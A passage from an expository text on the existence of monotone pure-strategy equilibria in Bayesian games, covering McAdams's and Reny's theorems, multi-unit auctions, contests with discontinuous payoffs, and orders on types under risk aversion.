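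We can average two strategies line by line. If one switches to the higher level at t₁ = 1 − t₂ and the other at t₁ = 1/2, the average switches at

t₁ = 3/4 − t₂/2

This jump point also moves left as t₂ rises, so the average is a monotone rule for that component. The same argument works with more dimensions.

In Athey's proof, a finite list of jump points describes a strategy, so Kakutani's theorem, which concerns finite-dimensional spaces, is enough. With multidimensional types, each jump point is a function of the type's other components, and no finite list of numbers can describe every such function. McAdams therefore uses a theorem from Glicksberg (1952). *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* extends Kakutani's result to a class of spaces that includes spaces of functions. The other conditions stay the same.

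The set of jump-point functions is compact because the functions are monotone and bounded, the same properties that Helly's theorem relies on. The closed graph follows from the density of types, as in Athey's proof. Most of the effort goes into proving convexity.

### Averages that use new actions

When actions are single numbers, the average of two strategies never uses an action that both of them skip. With several components it can. Suppose each of three components is 0 or 1, and two best responses, f and g, switch the components from 0 to 1 at these points along a line of types:

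| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| g | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

A type at 0.52 chooses (0, 0, 0) under f and (1, 1, 1) under g, but (1, 1, 0) under the average. Neither f nor g assigns (1, 1, 0) to any type on the line, and taking the join and meet of (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) only gives those two actions again. Athey's argument therefore doesn't show that (1, 1, 0) is optimal.

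The actions of other types fill the gap:

1. Under f, the type at 0.7 chooses (1, 0, 0). Its meet with (1, 1, 1), which is a best action for the type at 0.52, is (1, 0, 0). By the strong set order, the meet is best for the lower type, so (1, 0, 0) is best at 0.52.
2. Under g, the type at 0.2 chooses (0, 1, 0). Its join with (0, 0, 0), another best action at 0.52, is (0, 1, 0). The join is best for the higher type, so (0, 1, 0) is also best at 0.52.
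3. The best actions for a single type form a lattice, so the join of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which is (1, 1, 0), is best at 0.52 too.

This works in general. Let z be the action that the average of f and g assigns to a type t that isn't at a jump point. For every pair of components i and j, possibly the same, we look for a best action for t whose component i is at least zᵢ and whose component j is at most zⱼ. If we can always find one, z is optimal. For a fixed i, the meet of these actions over all j has component i equal to zᵢ, and its other components are no greater than those of z. The join of these meets over all i is z.

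To find the action for i and j, we compare the jump at which component i reaches zᵢ with the jump at which component j rises above zⱼ. On average across the strategies, the jump in i comes before t and the jump in j comes after it, so the jump in i must come first for at least one strategy, say f. Between these two jumps, f uses an action a whose component i is at least zᵢ and whose component j is at most zⱼ.

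If t lies between the two jumps, f assigns such an action to t. If t lies above both, component j of f's action at t is too high, so component j of g's action there cannot be too high, since otherwise the average would be too. The join of a with g's action at t then has the required components, and by the strong set order it is best for t. If t lies below both jumps, the same argument shows that the meet of a with g's action at t has the required components and is best for t.

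The average is therefore a best response, and a monotone equilibrium exists by Glicksberg's theorem. The argument also shows that z is a feasible action, which averaging the components separately does not guarantee.

### Auctions of several units

Suppose S identical units are for sale. Each bidder names a price for each unit, never more for a later unit than for an earlier one, and the S highest bids win. In a discriminatory auction, bidders pay their own winning bids. In a uniform-price auction, every unit sells at the same price, which lies between the lowest winning bid and the highest losing bid.

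In the first version of *Monotone Equilibrium in Multi-Unit Auctions*, McAdams (2002) observes that the value of what a bidder wins is always modular in the bidder's own bids: raising one bid changes the value by the same amount whatever the bidder's other bids are. For example, if two units are for sale and the rivals' highest bids are 5 and 3, a bidder wins a first unit by bidding more than 3 for it and a second by bidding more than 5 for it, so each bid decides whether the bidder wins one particular unit.

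Payments also separate in the discriminatory auction. With private values, McAdams (2008), in *Partial identification and testable restrictions in multi-unit auctions*, writes a risk-neutral bidder's interim payoff as the sum over units of

w_q(b_q)(v_q − b_q)

where v_q is the value of the q-th unit, b_q the bid for it and w_q(b_q) the probability of winning it. No term contains two different bids, so the payoff is modular in the bids. The cross derivative in b_q and v_q is the rate at which a higher bid raises the probability of winning, which is never negative. With independent types, both of McAdams's conditions therefore hold.

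In a uniform-price auction, a bidder's first and second bids aren't substitutes, even though a losing bid for a second unit can set the price of the first. Suppose the price is the highest losing bid, and a bidder raises the second bid from 2 to 3, with a first bid of either 4 or 6. If a first bid of 4 wins, so does 6, and raising the second bid changes the payment by the same amount in both cases. If 4 loses, at least S rival bids are above it, so a second bid of 3 can't win or set the price, even when the bidder wins a first unit with 6.

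McAdams (2006), in the published version of *Monotone Equilibrium in Multi-Unit Auctions*, proves that a monotone equilibrium exists in both kinds of auction when bidders are risk-neutral and have independent types. The types may have several dimensions, the value of a unit may depend on other bidders' types, and bidders may trade on both sides of the market. As McAdams (2004) specifies, prices and quantities must lie on discrete grids, but a bidder may value a second unit more than the first and may care how many units the others win.

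If bidders don't care what the others win, every mixed equilibrium is equivalent to some monotone equilibrium. In both equilibria, each bidder wins the same units for every combination of types, and each type of each bidder expects to pay the same amount. An analyst interested in expected revenue or surplus can therefore consider only monotone strategies.

To see why bids that fall with type make so little difference, suppose a type t bids b, a higher type t′ bids b′, and b is higher than b′ for some unit. By the strong set order, b ∨ b′ is also a best bid for t′, so t′ gains nothing by switching to it from b′. By quasisupermodularity, t would not lose from the same switch. But if t′ values every unit strictly more than t does, any extra units won would make the gain strictly larger for t′ than for t. So b ∨ b′ almost never wins more units than b′, and t′ expects to pay the same with either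 bid.

This result depends on its assumptions about risk and information. *On the failure of monotonicity in uniform-price auctions* (McAdams 2007) shows that even with private values, uniform-price auctions can have equilibria in undominated strategies where some bidders bid strictly less for some units when they value every unit strictly more. The exceptions are auctions where each bidder wants only one unit, or where bidders are risk-neutral and have independent values.

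## Reny's theorem: existence without convex best-reply sets

Most of the work in Athey's and McAdams's proofs goes into showing that an average of two monotone best responses is itself a best response. In 2011, Reny showed that an existence proof doesn't need this step. It only needs a way to shrink a player's set of monotone best responses continuously to a single strategy without leaving the set, and the definition of a best response provides one almost directly.

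### Combining best responses type by type

A strategy is a best response if it gives almost every type an optimal action. A player can therefore follow one best response for some types and another for the rest, and the combined strategy is still a best response. Averaging two best responses, however, can give a type a new action, which may not be optimal.

The earlier example with three actions shows how this helps when convexity fails. Suppose a player's type is uniform between 0 and 1, and middle is no longer a best action for types between 0.2 and 0.6:

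| Type | Best actions |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | low |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | low, high |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | middle, high |
| Above 0.8 | high |

The strategies with jump points (0.2, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.8) are both optimal, but the strategy with their average jump points, (0.4, 0.5), is not. The set of best replies is therefore not convex, so Kakutani's theorem doesn't apply.

But we can still get from the second strategy to the first. Let s be any monotone best response, and let s̄ be the largest one, which here jumps from low to high at 0.2. Start with s and place a cutoff at type 1. Then move the cutoff to the left, keeping s below it and using s̄ above it:

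| Cutoff | Types choosing low | Types choosing middle | Types choosing high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | above 0.8 |
| 0.7 | below 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.7 | above 0.7 |
| 0.5 | below 0.5 | none | above 0.5 |
| 0.2 or less | below 0.2 | none | above 0.2 |

Every strategy in the table is a monotone best response. The optimal lists of jump points all lie on a bent line that runs from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 0.6) and then along the diagonal to (0.2, 0.2).

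### The contraction

A set is contractible if we can shrink it continuously, within itself, to one of its points. A convex set is contractible because every point can move to a chosen point in a straight line. A plus sign is contractible but not convex, and a set of two separate points is neither.

Reny's contraction uses a number τ that rises from 0 to 1, with the cutoff at 1 − τ:

h(τ, s)(t) = s(t) if t ≤ 1 − τ and τ < 1, and s̄(t) otherwise

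At τ = 0 this equals s except on a set of probability zero, and at τ = 1 it equals s̄. We need to check three things for τ between 0 and 1.

First, h(τ, s) is a best response, because almost every type takes an action that is optimal for it. Second, it is monotone. Both s and s̄ are monotone, so the action could fall only at the cutoff, where the player switches from s to s̄, and it doesn't fall there because s̄ is at least as high as s for every type. If we used an arbitrary best response above the cutoff, the action could fall.

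Third, h(τ, s) changes continuously with τ and s. Reny measures the distance between two strategies as the average gap between their actions over all types. When types are uniform, moving the cutoff by 0.01 changes the actions of at most 1% of types. A small change in s also changes the result only slightly, since the old and new results differ only below the cutoff.

The contraction needs atomless types in the third step. Suppose type 0.5 has probability 0.3 and is indifferent between the low and high actions. When the cutoff passes 0.5, this type switches from low to high, and the strategy jumps by a fixed amount. With finitely many actions, there is no more gradual path.

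### A fixed-point theorem for contractible sets

Samuel Eilenberg and Deane Montgomery proved a theorem in 1946 that implies the following result. *Let K be a nonempty compact absolute retract, and let Γ assign to each point X of K a nonempty contractible subset Γ(X) of K. If Γ has a closed graph, some X belongs to Γ(X).*

This theorem weakens the two convexity assumptions in Kakutani's theorem. The sets Γ(X) need only be contractible, and K need only be an absolute retract, which we define below.

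McLennan (2006), in *Fixed Point Theorems*, describes a result that helps explain the theorem. When the sets Γ(X) are contractible, there are continuous functions whose graphs lie as close as we like to the graph of Γ. Each of these functions has a fixed point. As the approximation improves, some sequence of these fixed points converges, and its limit is a fixed point of Γ because the graph of Γ is closed.

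In the earlier example, Γ(X) is {1} when X is below 1/2, {0} when X is above 1/2, and {0, 1} when X is 1/2. A continuous function that starts near 1 and ends near 0 must take the value 1/2 somewhere, and there it is far from the graph of Γ. The approximation fails because {0, 1} is not contractible.

It is not enough for K itself to be compact and contractible. Kinoshita (1953), in *On some contractible continua without fixed point property*, gave counterexamples to the conjecture that every continuous function from such a set to itself has a fixed point.

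The theorem avoids these by requiring K to be an absolute retract, which means a retract of every metric space that contains it as a closed subset. A subset K of a larger space is a retract if some continuous map takes the whole space onto K and leaves every point of K where it is. If every continuous function from the larger space to itself has a fixed point, then so does every continuous function g from K to itself. Applying the map onto K first and then g gives a continuous function on the larger space, which has a fixed point. That point lies in K because g only takes values there, and the map onto K doesn't move it, so it is a fixed point of g.

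### Semilattices and a strategy space with three arms

When actions have several components, a player may have two best responses that we can't rank, so it isn't obvious that a largest one exists. Reny assumes that each player's actions form a semilattice, which means every two actions have a join. A lattice also requires every two actions to have a meet.

Suppose a firm has promised to spend at least 6 in total on two kinds of advertising. It can choose (4, 2), (2, 4) and their join (4, 4), but not their meet (2, 2), so its actions form a semilattice but not a lattice. A firm that can spend at most 6 can choose (2, 2) but not (4, 4). Reny notes that defining semilattices by joins instead of meets is only a convention, so a version of the theorem with meets applies to this firm.

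A set of strategies is join-closed if, for any two strategies in the set, it also contains the strategy that gives each type the join of the two actions they prescribe. The set of best responses is automatically join-closed when actions are single numbers, because the larger of two optimal actions is one of the two. When actions have several components, the join may be a third action, and we have to show that it is optimal too.

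Reny uses a set of four actions to show what the earlier methods cannot handle:

(1, 0), (1/2, 1/2), (0, 1) and (1, 1)

We might read these as a full television campaign, half of each campaign, a full newspaper campaign, and both campaigns in full. We can't rank any two of the first three actions, but (1, 1) is above them all. The actions form a semilattice, since the join of any two different actions is (1, 1).

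With types between 0 and 1, a player using a monotone strategy can only choose one of the first three actions for types up to some c and (1, 1) for higher types. For each of these three actions, the possible values of c form a line segment. The segments meet at c = 0, where the player always chooses (1, 1), so the space of monotone strategies is three line segments joined at one end.

This space can't be stretched or bent into a convex set, because removing the point where its segments meet leaves three separate pieces, while removing a point from a convex set leaves at most two. Kakutani's and Glicksberg's theorems therefore don't apply directly. But the space is an absolute retract, and it is contractible because we can slide every strategy along its segment to the common point.

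More generally, we can move from any monotone strategy f to any other, g, through their join. We first replace f with the join, from the highest types down, and then replace the join with g, from the lowest types up. Every strategy along the way is monotone. Reny uses this path to show that the strategy space is an absolute retract in games with many kinds of action sets.

### Theorem 4.1

Reny's main theorem makes six assumptions about each player:

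| | What it requires | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | The order on types is measurable, so events such as "the type is above t" have probabilities | Makes the other conditions on types meaningful |
| G.2 | Types are atomless | Makes the contraction continuous |
| G.3 | There is a countable list of types such that every set of types with positive probability contains two types with a member of the list between them | Ensures that sequences of monotone strategies have convergent subsequences |
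| G.4 | Actions form a compact semilattice, and limits preserve their order | Ensures that largest actions exist |
| G.5 | Either the actions form a convex set and averaging preserves their order, or joins are continuous and the join of any set of actions near a given action is also near it | Makes the strategy space an absolute retract |
| G.6 | Payoffs are bounded, measurable, and continuous in the actions | Ensures that best actions exist and that best responses have a closed graph |

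(The convex case of G.5 also has a technical condition on the space that contains the actions.)

*If G.1 to G.6 hold, and each player's set of monotone best responses is nonempty and join-closed whenever the others use monotone strategies, the game has a monotone equilibrium.*

These assumptions are easy to check in many applications. G.1 to G.3 hold if types are vectors with a density on a box, even if the density is zero in places. A type may also come from one of several boxes with different numbers of dimensions. G.4 and G.5 hold if actions are vectors in a closed and bounded set that contains the coordinatewise maximum of any two of its members. Types and actions can also be functions, as when a bidder for shares knows the value of each additional share and submits a demand schedule.

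The theorem doesn't require the types to have a joint density. For instance, two players may observe the same number, uniform between 0 and 1, which neither Athey's theorem nor Milgrom and Weber's allows. If one player's jump point moves from 0.40 to 0.41, the other player with type 0.405 is certain to face a different action, so that type's interim payoff jumps. But this affects only 1% of types, so the player's expected payoff over all types changes little. Reny's proof relies on continuity of this overall payoff, whereas Athey's relies on continuity of each type's interim payoff.

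For types with several components, the contraction needs a new cutoff. Reny assigns each type t a number Φ(t) between 0 and 1 that never falls as the type rises. The player follows s where Φ(t) is at most 1 − τ and s̄ elsewhere, so raising the type can't switch the player from s̄ back to s. For two components between 0 and 1 with a joint density, Φ can be their average. The cutoff is then a downward-sloping line that moves across the square of types from the top right corner to the bottom left as τ rises.

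In general, Reny numbers the types on the countable list in G.3 as t₁, t₂, and so on, and defines

Φ(t) = the sum of 2⁻ᵏ over every k for which t ≥ tₖ

For the contraction to be continuous, no single value of Φ can have positive probability. If one did, then by G.3 the types with that value would include two with some tₖ between them. The higher of the two would count tₖ in its sum and the lower would not, so their values of Φ would differ. (Reny first removes the listed types themselves, which have probability zero.)

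Reny uses the same method to show that a symmetric game has a symmetric monotone equilibrium if the condition on best responses holds whenever all the opponents use the same monotone strategy. Here he applies the fixed-point theorem to a single player's strategies, looking for one that is a best response when everyone else uses it too.

Under the other result, an equilibrium exists within a chosen set of strategies, such as those that never bid more for a unit than it is worth. The set must contain the join of any two of its strategies, any strategy that follows one of the two for some types and the other for the rest, and the limits of its sequences. It must also contain a monotone best response whenever the opponents use monotone strategies from their own chosen sets.

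### Conditions that guarantee monotone best responses

To apply Theorem 4.1, we have to show that the set of monotone best responses is nonempty and join-closed. We assume G.1 to G.6 throughout. Reny's Proposition 4.4 gives three conditions on a player's interim payoff V when the opponents use monotone strategies. Each condition implies the next.

The strongest condition is that the player's actions form a lattice and V satisfies weak single crossing and weak quasisupermodularity. Each weak property keeps only the half of the original definition that concerns weak preferences.

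The next condition is that every type has a best action and that best actions are monotone, meaning that if a is best for t and a′ is best for t′ ≥ t, then a ∨ a′ is best for t′.

The weakest condition is the hypothesis of Theorem 4.1 itself, that the set of monotone best responses is nonempty and join-closed.

The first condition implies the second. Payoffs are continuous and the action set is compact, so best actions exist, and Milgrom and Shannon's argument that a ∨ a′ is best for t′ uses only the weak halves.

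The second condition implies the third. Setting t′ = t shows that the join of two best actions for one type is also best for that type, so the set of monotone best responses is join-closed. Let ā(t) be the join of all the best actions for t. It is a best action, because the set of best actions is compact and contains the join of any two of its members. If t′ is higher than t, then ā(t) ∨ ā(t′) is best for t′. It can't exceed ā(t′), the largest best action for t′, so ā(t′) is at least as high as ā(t). The strategy ā is therefore a monotone best response.

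For smooth payoffs there is also a derivative test. Suppose actions and types are vectors as described above, and the set of feasible actions also contains the coordinatewise minimum of any two of its members. Then it is enough that the cross derivatives of V are never negative, both for any two different components of the player's own action and for any component of the action paired with any component of the type.

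### What single crossing is for

The contraction doesn't use single crossing. In Reny's account, single crossing only helps ensure that a monotone best response exists. Athey and McAdams also use it to prove convexity, and for that they need the strict half of the condition.

The three-action example satisfies the weak half of single crossing but not the strict half, and its best actions don't rise in the strong set order. High is best for type 0.45, and high and middle are both best for type 0.7. The strong set order would therefore require middle to be best for type 0.45 too, but it isn't. For these two types, Reny's condition requires only that high be best for type 0.7.

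This difference matters for the affiliated first-price auctions described earlier in which the density of types has gaps. They satisfy weak single crossing, so Theorem 4.1 applies to them on a finite grid of bids, even if the density is not constant on boxes.

Players can have monotone best responses even without weak single crossing. If a player's actions form an interval, the interval dominance order of Quah and Strulovici is enough. In Reny and Zamir's auctions, weak single crossing can fail, but best responses are still monotone when bidders choose from separate grids of bids. Each bid is a single number, so the sets of best responses are automatically join-closed and Theorem 4.1 applies.

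Monotone best responses are still essential. In the matching-pennies game on the triangle, player 2 has no monotone best response to most of player 1's monotone strategies, and a better fixed-point theorem can't change that.

### Why some types must be ranked

When types have several components, many pairs of types can't be ranked. G.3 implies that no atomless set of types with positive probability can consist entirely of types that can't be ranked against each other. For example, it rules out an atomless distribution of types in which a bidder's values for two goods always add up to 1. One value falls whenever the other rises, so no two distinct types can be ranked.

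Every strategy then counts as monotone, because monotonicity only restricts the actions of types that are ranked relative to each other. The monotone strategies therefore include a sequence that alternates between a low and a high action on ever thinner slices of types, and this sequence has no convergent subsequence.

The matching-pennies game on the triangle shows that the theorem would be false without G.3. Suppose we write each player's type t as the pair (t, 1 − t), which carries the same information. No two types are now ranked, so every strategy is monotone and every player always has a monotone best response. The game also satisfies all the other assumptions except G.3, but it has no pure equilibrium.

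A different order on types can sometimes help, as in Reny's own applications. In *On The Existence of Equilibrium In Bayesian Games Without Complementarities*, Meneghel and Tourky (2019) generalise the approach to strategies that need not be monotone and orders that need not form a semilattice. They also use Eilenberg and Montgomery's theorem.

### Contests with discontinuous payoffs

G.6 requires payoffs to be continuous in the actions. This always holds with finitely many actions, so Theorem 4.1 covers auctions with bids on a grid, but it doesn't cover a first-price or all-pay auction with a continuum of bids. One remedy is to take limits of finer grids, as Athey does. Prokopovych and Yannelis (2023), in *On monotone pure-strategy Bayesian-Nash equilibria of a generalized contest*, work with the continuum directly.

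In their model, contestants compete for a prize and may bear a cost whether or not they win. Contestant i's payoff from the bids b when the types are t is

pᵢ(b)Wᵢ(b, t) − Cᵢ(b, t)

where pᵢ is the probability of winning, Wᵢ the value of the prize and Cᵢ the cost. In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins, so payoffs can jump wherever the highest bids tie. In a lottery contest, each contestant's chance of winning is their share of the total bids, so payoffs jump only when everyone bids zero. The model covers both kinds of contest. It also covers research contests in which one firm's spending benefits its rival, but not wars of attrition with a finite horizon.

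Affiliation doesn't help much here. A contestant with a high type expects strong rivals, and so may expect a higher bid to add less to the chance of winning. Prokopovych and Yannelis instead use a condition from the literature on all-pay auctions. It says that the product

Wᵢ(b, t) f(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ)

must never fall as tᵢ rises, whatever the bids and the opponents' types. Suppose the value of the prize doesn't depend on the bids, and the cost depends only on the contestant's own bid. Then the gain from raising the bid from b to b′ is the integral over the opponents' types of this product times the increase in the probability of winning, minus the extra cost. That increase is never negative, so the gain never falls as the contestant's type rises, and the payoff has increasing differences.

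For independent types, the condition requires only that the value never fall as the contestant's own type rises. Correlation can make it demanding. In the matching game described earlier, the density at low opponent types falls from 1.6 to 0.4 when a player's own type passes 1/2. With those beliefs, the value of the prize would have to at least quadruple at that point to satisfy the condition. But the condition can hold even when types are not affiliated, as in Prokopovych and Yannelis's example with two contestants, the joint density (t₁ + t₂ + 2)/3 and a prize worth tᵢ to contestant i.

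When payoffs jump, a contestant may have no best response. Prokopovych and Yannelis therefore consider strategies that give almost every type a payoff within ε of the supremum of the payoffs it could get. We can still combine two such strategies type by type. But the set of these strategies may have no largest member, so Reny's contraction may have nothing to shrink the set to.

Any finite collection of strategies has a largest member once we add the strategy that gives each type the highest of its bids in the collection. Prokopovych and Yannelis build a set around each finite collection by repeatedly adding the maximum of two strategies, and strategies that switch from one strategy to such a maximum at a cutoff. Reny's contraction shrinks this set to its largest member. A set of strategies is H-convex if it contains the set built this way around each of its finite collections. The set of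 near-best responses is H-convex even though it may not be contractible.

A fixed-point theorem for H-convex sets, which Charles Horvath derived from an earlier result by Felix Browder, then gives an approximate equilibrium. The theorem requires that, for any strategies of the opponents, the contestant has a near-best response that stays near-best when those strategies change slightly. This condition replaces the requirement of a closed graph. The contestant can meet it by avoiding bids that any opponent makes with positive probability, because small changes in the opponents' strategies then have little effect on the payoff.

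It is important that near-best responses do well for almost every type and not only on average. Prokopovych and Yannelis show this with an all-pay auction for a prize worth 2. The rival bids 0, 0.35 or 0.75 with equal probability, and the bidder makes one bid for types below 1/2 and another for types above it:

| Bid for low types | Bid for high types | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.83 |
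| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.50 |

The third strategy is the average of the first two and earns much less than either. Reny's 1999 existence theorem for discontinuous games therefore doesn't apply, because it requires an average of two strategies to earn at least as much as the worse of the two. Taking the higher bid for each type can also reduce the payoff. If the rival always bids 0, the first two strategies each earn 1.5, while bidding 0.4 with low types and 0.8 with high types earns 1.4. This doesn't happen when both strategies are near-best for almost every type, because the higher bid is then near-best too.

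As ε shrinks to zero, some sequence of the approximate equilibria converges by Helly's theorem, and Prokopovych and Yannelis show that the limit is an exact equilibrium. In an all-pay auction, ties for the highest bid have probability zero in the limit because each tied contestant would already have to be nearly certain to win, much as in Reny and Zamir's proof. The argument requires the prize to have a positive value for almost every type, but that value need not strictly increase with type.

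## Choosing the order on types so that best replies are monotone

Whether a strategy is monotone depends on which types count as higher. If a type is a single number, such as a bidder's value, the obvious order is numerical. If a type has several components, McAdams's theorem uses the componentwise order, which ranks one type above another when no component is lower. Reny's Theorem 4.1 works with any order that ranks enough types, so a game whose best replies don't rise with type under the componentwise order may still have a monotone equilibrium under another.

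### Bidding less when every unit is worth more

McAdams proved that a uniform-price auction of several units has a monotone equilibrium if bidders are risk-neutral and have independent types. His 2007 paper shows by example that risk aversion can change this result. According to Reny, the example's only monotone equilibria are trivial ones, in which one bidder bids very high for every unit and the others bid zero.

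An example with two units and one rival shows the problem. The rival bids 0.5 for a first unit and, with equal probability, 0.5 or 0.1 for a second. The price is the highest losing bid. A bidder whose first bid is 0.6 is sure to win one unit and must choose a second bid. Bidding 0.6 again wins both units at 0.5 each. Bidding 0 wins only one unit, at a price of 0.5 or 0.1. No other second bid does better than both of these.

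Suppose the bidder's utility is the square root of the surplus, and the second unit is worth 0.68:

| Value of the first unit | Surplus from the high bid | Surplus from the low bid | Utility from the high bid | Utility from the low bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.18 or 0.58 | 0.600 | 0.593 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 or 0.90 | 0.825 | 0.828 |

The high bid is better by about 0.007 when the first unit is worth 0.68, but the low bid is better by about 0.003 when the first unit is worth 1. The low bid remains better if the second unit's value also rises, for instance to 0.685, so the bidder bids less for the second unit even though both units are worth more.

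In both rows, bidding high lowers average surplus by 0.02 and removes the gamble on the price. The bidder in the top row would give up as much as 0.028 to avoid this gamble, but the bidder in the bottom row would give up only 0.015, because a richer bidder minds the gamble less. Reny's more general explanation is that a risk-averse bidder who earns more on the first unit gains less utility from a second, and so has more reason to bid low for it to keep the price down.

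Bids can also fall with type for other reasons. *Bidding Lower with Higher Values in Multi-Object Auction* (McAdams 2002) gives examples with affiliated one-dimensional types. In one, every equilibrium has a bidder who lowers their bids on all units as their type rises. This happens in uniform-price auctions and in auctions where winners pay their own bids. When the objects differ, bids on some packages can fall with type even if types are independent. The new order below deals only with the effect of risk aversion, for identical units and independent types.

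### An order based on marginal utility

Suppose m units are for sale, and a bidder's values for them are t₁ ≥ t₂ ≥ … ≥ tₘ, each between 0 and 1. With bids also between 0 and 1, the bidder's surplus lies between −m and m. For a bidder with a concave utility function u, Reny defines

α = u′(−m)/u′(m) − 1

The ratio compares how much an extra unit of money is worth to the bidder after the largest possible loss with how much it is worth after the largest possible gain. A risk-neutral bidder has α = 0, and a more risk-averse bidder has a larger α.

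A type t′ is higher than t in the new order if t₁′ ≥ t₁ and, for every later unit k,

tₖ′ − tₖ ≥ α[(t₁′ − t₁) + … + (tₖ₋₁′ − tₖ₋₁)]

So the value of each later unit must rise by at least α times the total rise in the values of the earlier ones. With α = 0.5, the type (0.9, 0.5) is higher than (0.8, 0.4), because the second value rises by 0.1 and only needs to rise by 0.05. The type (0.9, 0.42) is not ranked against (0.8, 0.4), although both its values are higher. Setting α = 0 gives the usual order.

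The definition requires a utility function that is defined for losses, and the square root is not. But any α above 0.016 would leave the types (0.68, 0.68) and (1, 0.685) in the numerical case unranked, so a lower second bid by type (1, 0.685) would not violate monotonicity.

To see why single crossing holds in the new order, fix the rivals' bids and the tie-breaking order. Suppose the bidder wins k units with a high bid and j units with a low bid, and let dᵢ be the higher type's value for unit i minus the lower type's. Raising bids never reduces the price or the number of units won, so k is at least j.

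If j = k, both surpluses rise by the same amount. The high bid leaves the bidder with less money, so this amount adds at least as much utility after the high bid as after the low bid.

If j < k, the utility from the high bid rises by at least

u′(m)(d₁ + … + dⱼ₊₁)

because the bidder also wins unit j + 1, and extra money is never worth less than u′(m). The utility from the low bid rises by at most

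u′(−m)(d₁ + … + dⱼ) = (1 + α)u′(m)(d₁ + … + dⱼ)

The order requires dⱼ₊₁ to be at least α(d₁ + … + dⱼ), so as the type rises, the utility from the high bid rises by at least as much as the utility from the low bid. The gain from bidding high therefore never falls with type, whatever the rivals bid. Since types are independent, the average gain never falls either.

Quasisupermodularity also holds, even under risk aversion. Suppose two units are for sale and the rivals bid 5 and 1. A bidder who bids (6, 2) wins one unit at a price of 2, and a bidder who bids (4, 3) wins one at 3. The join (6, 3) wins one unit at 3, and the meet (4, 2) wins one at 2. McAdams showed that any two bids lead to the same pair of outcomes as their join and meet if the order for breaking ties is fixed. The two bids therefore give the same total utility as their join and meet, whatever the utility function.

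Theorem 4.1 also requires any set of types with positive probability to contain types that are ranked. The new order satisfies this if types have a density, because some lines through the space of types consist entirely of ranked types. With two units and α = 0.5, any line with a slope of at least 0.5 has this property.

Reny concludes that *a uniform-price auction with independent types and risk-neutral or risk-averse bidders has an equilibrium that is monotone in the new order, if bids lie on a finite grid.* The value of a unit may also depend on rivals' types, provided that the resulting values satisfy the condition on differences for every list of rivals' types.

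### Excluding trivial equilibria

To exclude the trivial equilibria, Reny considers only strategies in which a bidder never bids more for a unit than its value rounded up to the nearest allowed bid. With private values, bidding slightly above value can make sense when bids are restricted to a grid. If bids are multiples of 0.1 and a unit is worth 0.58, a bidder who bids 0.6 beats a rival's bid of 0.5 and pays 0.5, while a bidder who bids 0.5 only ties. Raising the bid from 0.6 to 0.7 has no such advantage.

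Capping the bids in any monotone best reply at this limit does not lower the bidder's payoff, because the bidder pays no more for the units still won and could not have profited from the units now lost. The limit never falls as values rise, so the capped strategy is also monotone.

With private values, the result extends to auctions in which bidders can bid any nonnegative number. If a strategy never bids above value, rounding its bids up to multiples of 1/n lowers the bidder's surplus by at most 2m/n, since the price rises by at most 1/n and the bidder loses at most 1/n on any extra unit won. An equilibrium on a fine grid is therefore almost an equilibrium when all bids are allowed, and the limit of these equilibria as the grid becomes finer is an exact equilibrium. This holds for any tie-breaking rule, and ties have probability zero in the limit.

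### What the new order predicts

With two units, the theorem implies that neither bid falls if the second unit's value rises and the first's stays the same, or if the first unit's value rises and the second's rises by at least α times as much. If only the first unit's value rises, the theorem implies nothing about the bids, and the second bid may rise or fall.

A larger α means that the theorem predicts less. Suppose types are uniform over all pairs with 0 ≤ t₂ ≤ t₁ ≤ 1. For α up to 1, the probability that two independently drawn types are ranked is

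(2 − α)/3

This is 2/3 for a risk-neutral bidder, 1/2 when α is 0.5 and 1/3 when α is 1.

Even mild risk aversion can make α large. For the utility function u(x) = −e^(−rx) with m units, α = e^(2rm) − 1. A bidder with r = 0.1 would pay only about 0.05 to avoid an even gamble between winning and losing 1, but α is 0.49 with two units and 6.4 with ten. Each value must rise by α times the total rise in all the earlier ones, so with ten units the tenth value must rise more than 50 million times as much as the first. The theorem still guarantees a pure equilibrium, but it implies almost nothing about how bids respond to the value of the first unit.

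Part of the reason is that α is set for the worst case, in which a bidder pays 1 for each of ten worthless units. A bound based on the surpluses that can occur in a particular auction would rank more types.

We could also describe types in new coordinates, so that the order becomes the usual coordinatewise one. With two units, the new coordinates are x₁ = t₁ and x₂ = t₂ − αt₁. McAdams's theorem still would not apply, because it requires each coordinate to vary over its own fixed interval, but the possible pairs (x₁, x₂) form a triangle.

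### When winners pay their own bids

For discriminatory auctions, Reny assumes private values, independent types and constant absolute risk aversion. Under constant absolute risk aversion, the amount a bidder would pay to avoid a gamble doesn't depend on the bidder's wealth. In the uniform-price example, such a bidder would make the same choice whatever the first unit was worth.

But single crossing can still fail under the usual order. Let utility be 1 − 2^(−x), where x is the surplus. Three units are for sale, and a bidder compares the bids (1, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 1). With probability 0.1 the rivals are strong, and the bidder wins one unit with either bid. Otherwise the low bid wins two units and the high bid wins three:

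| Values | Change in utility from bidding high, strong rivals | Change in utility from bidding high, weak rivals | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 3) | −0.125 | 0.0156 | 0.0016 |
| (4, 4, 3) | −0.125 | 0.0078 | −0.0055 |

The second unit's value matters only if the bidder wins at least two units. A rise in this value makes the bidder richer in that case, which halves the utility gained from bidding high but doesn't reduce the cost of the higher first bid when the rivals are strong. The new order solves this problem because it requires the third unit's value to rise too.

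Quasisupermodularity also fails, and changing the order on types cannot restore it, because it concerns the choices of a single type. Suppose two units are worth 3 and 1 to a bidder with the same utility function. A first bid of 1 wins at least one unit with probability 0.7, and a first bid of 2 always does. A second bid of 0 wins a second unit with probability 0.4. The expected utilities are:

| | First bid 1 | First bid 2 |
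|---|---|---|
| Second bid 0 | 0.575 | 0.600 |
| Second bid 1 | 0.525 | 0.500 |

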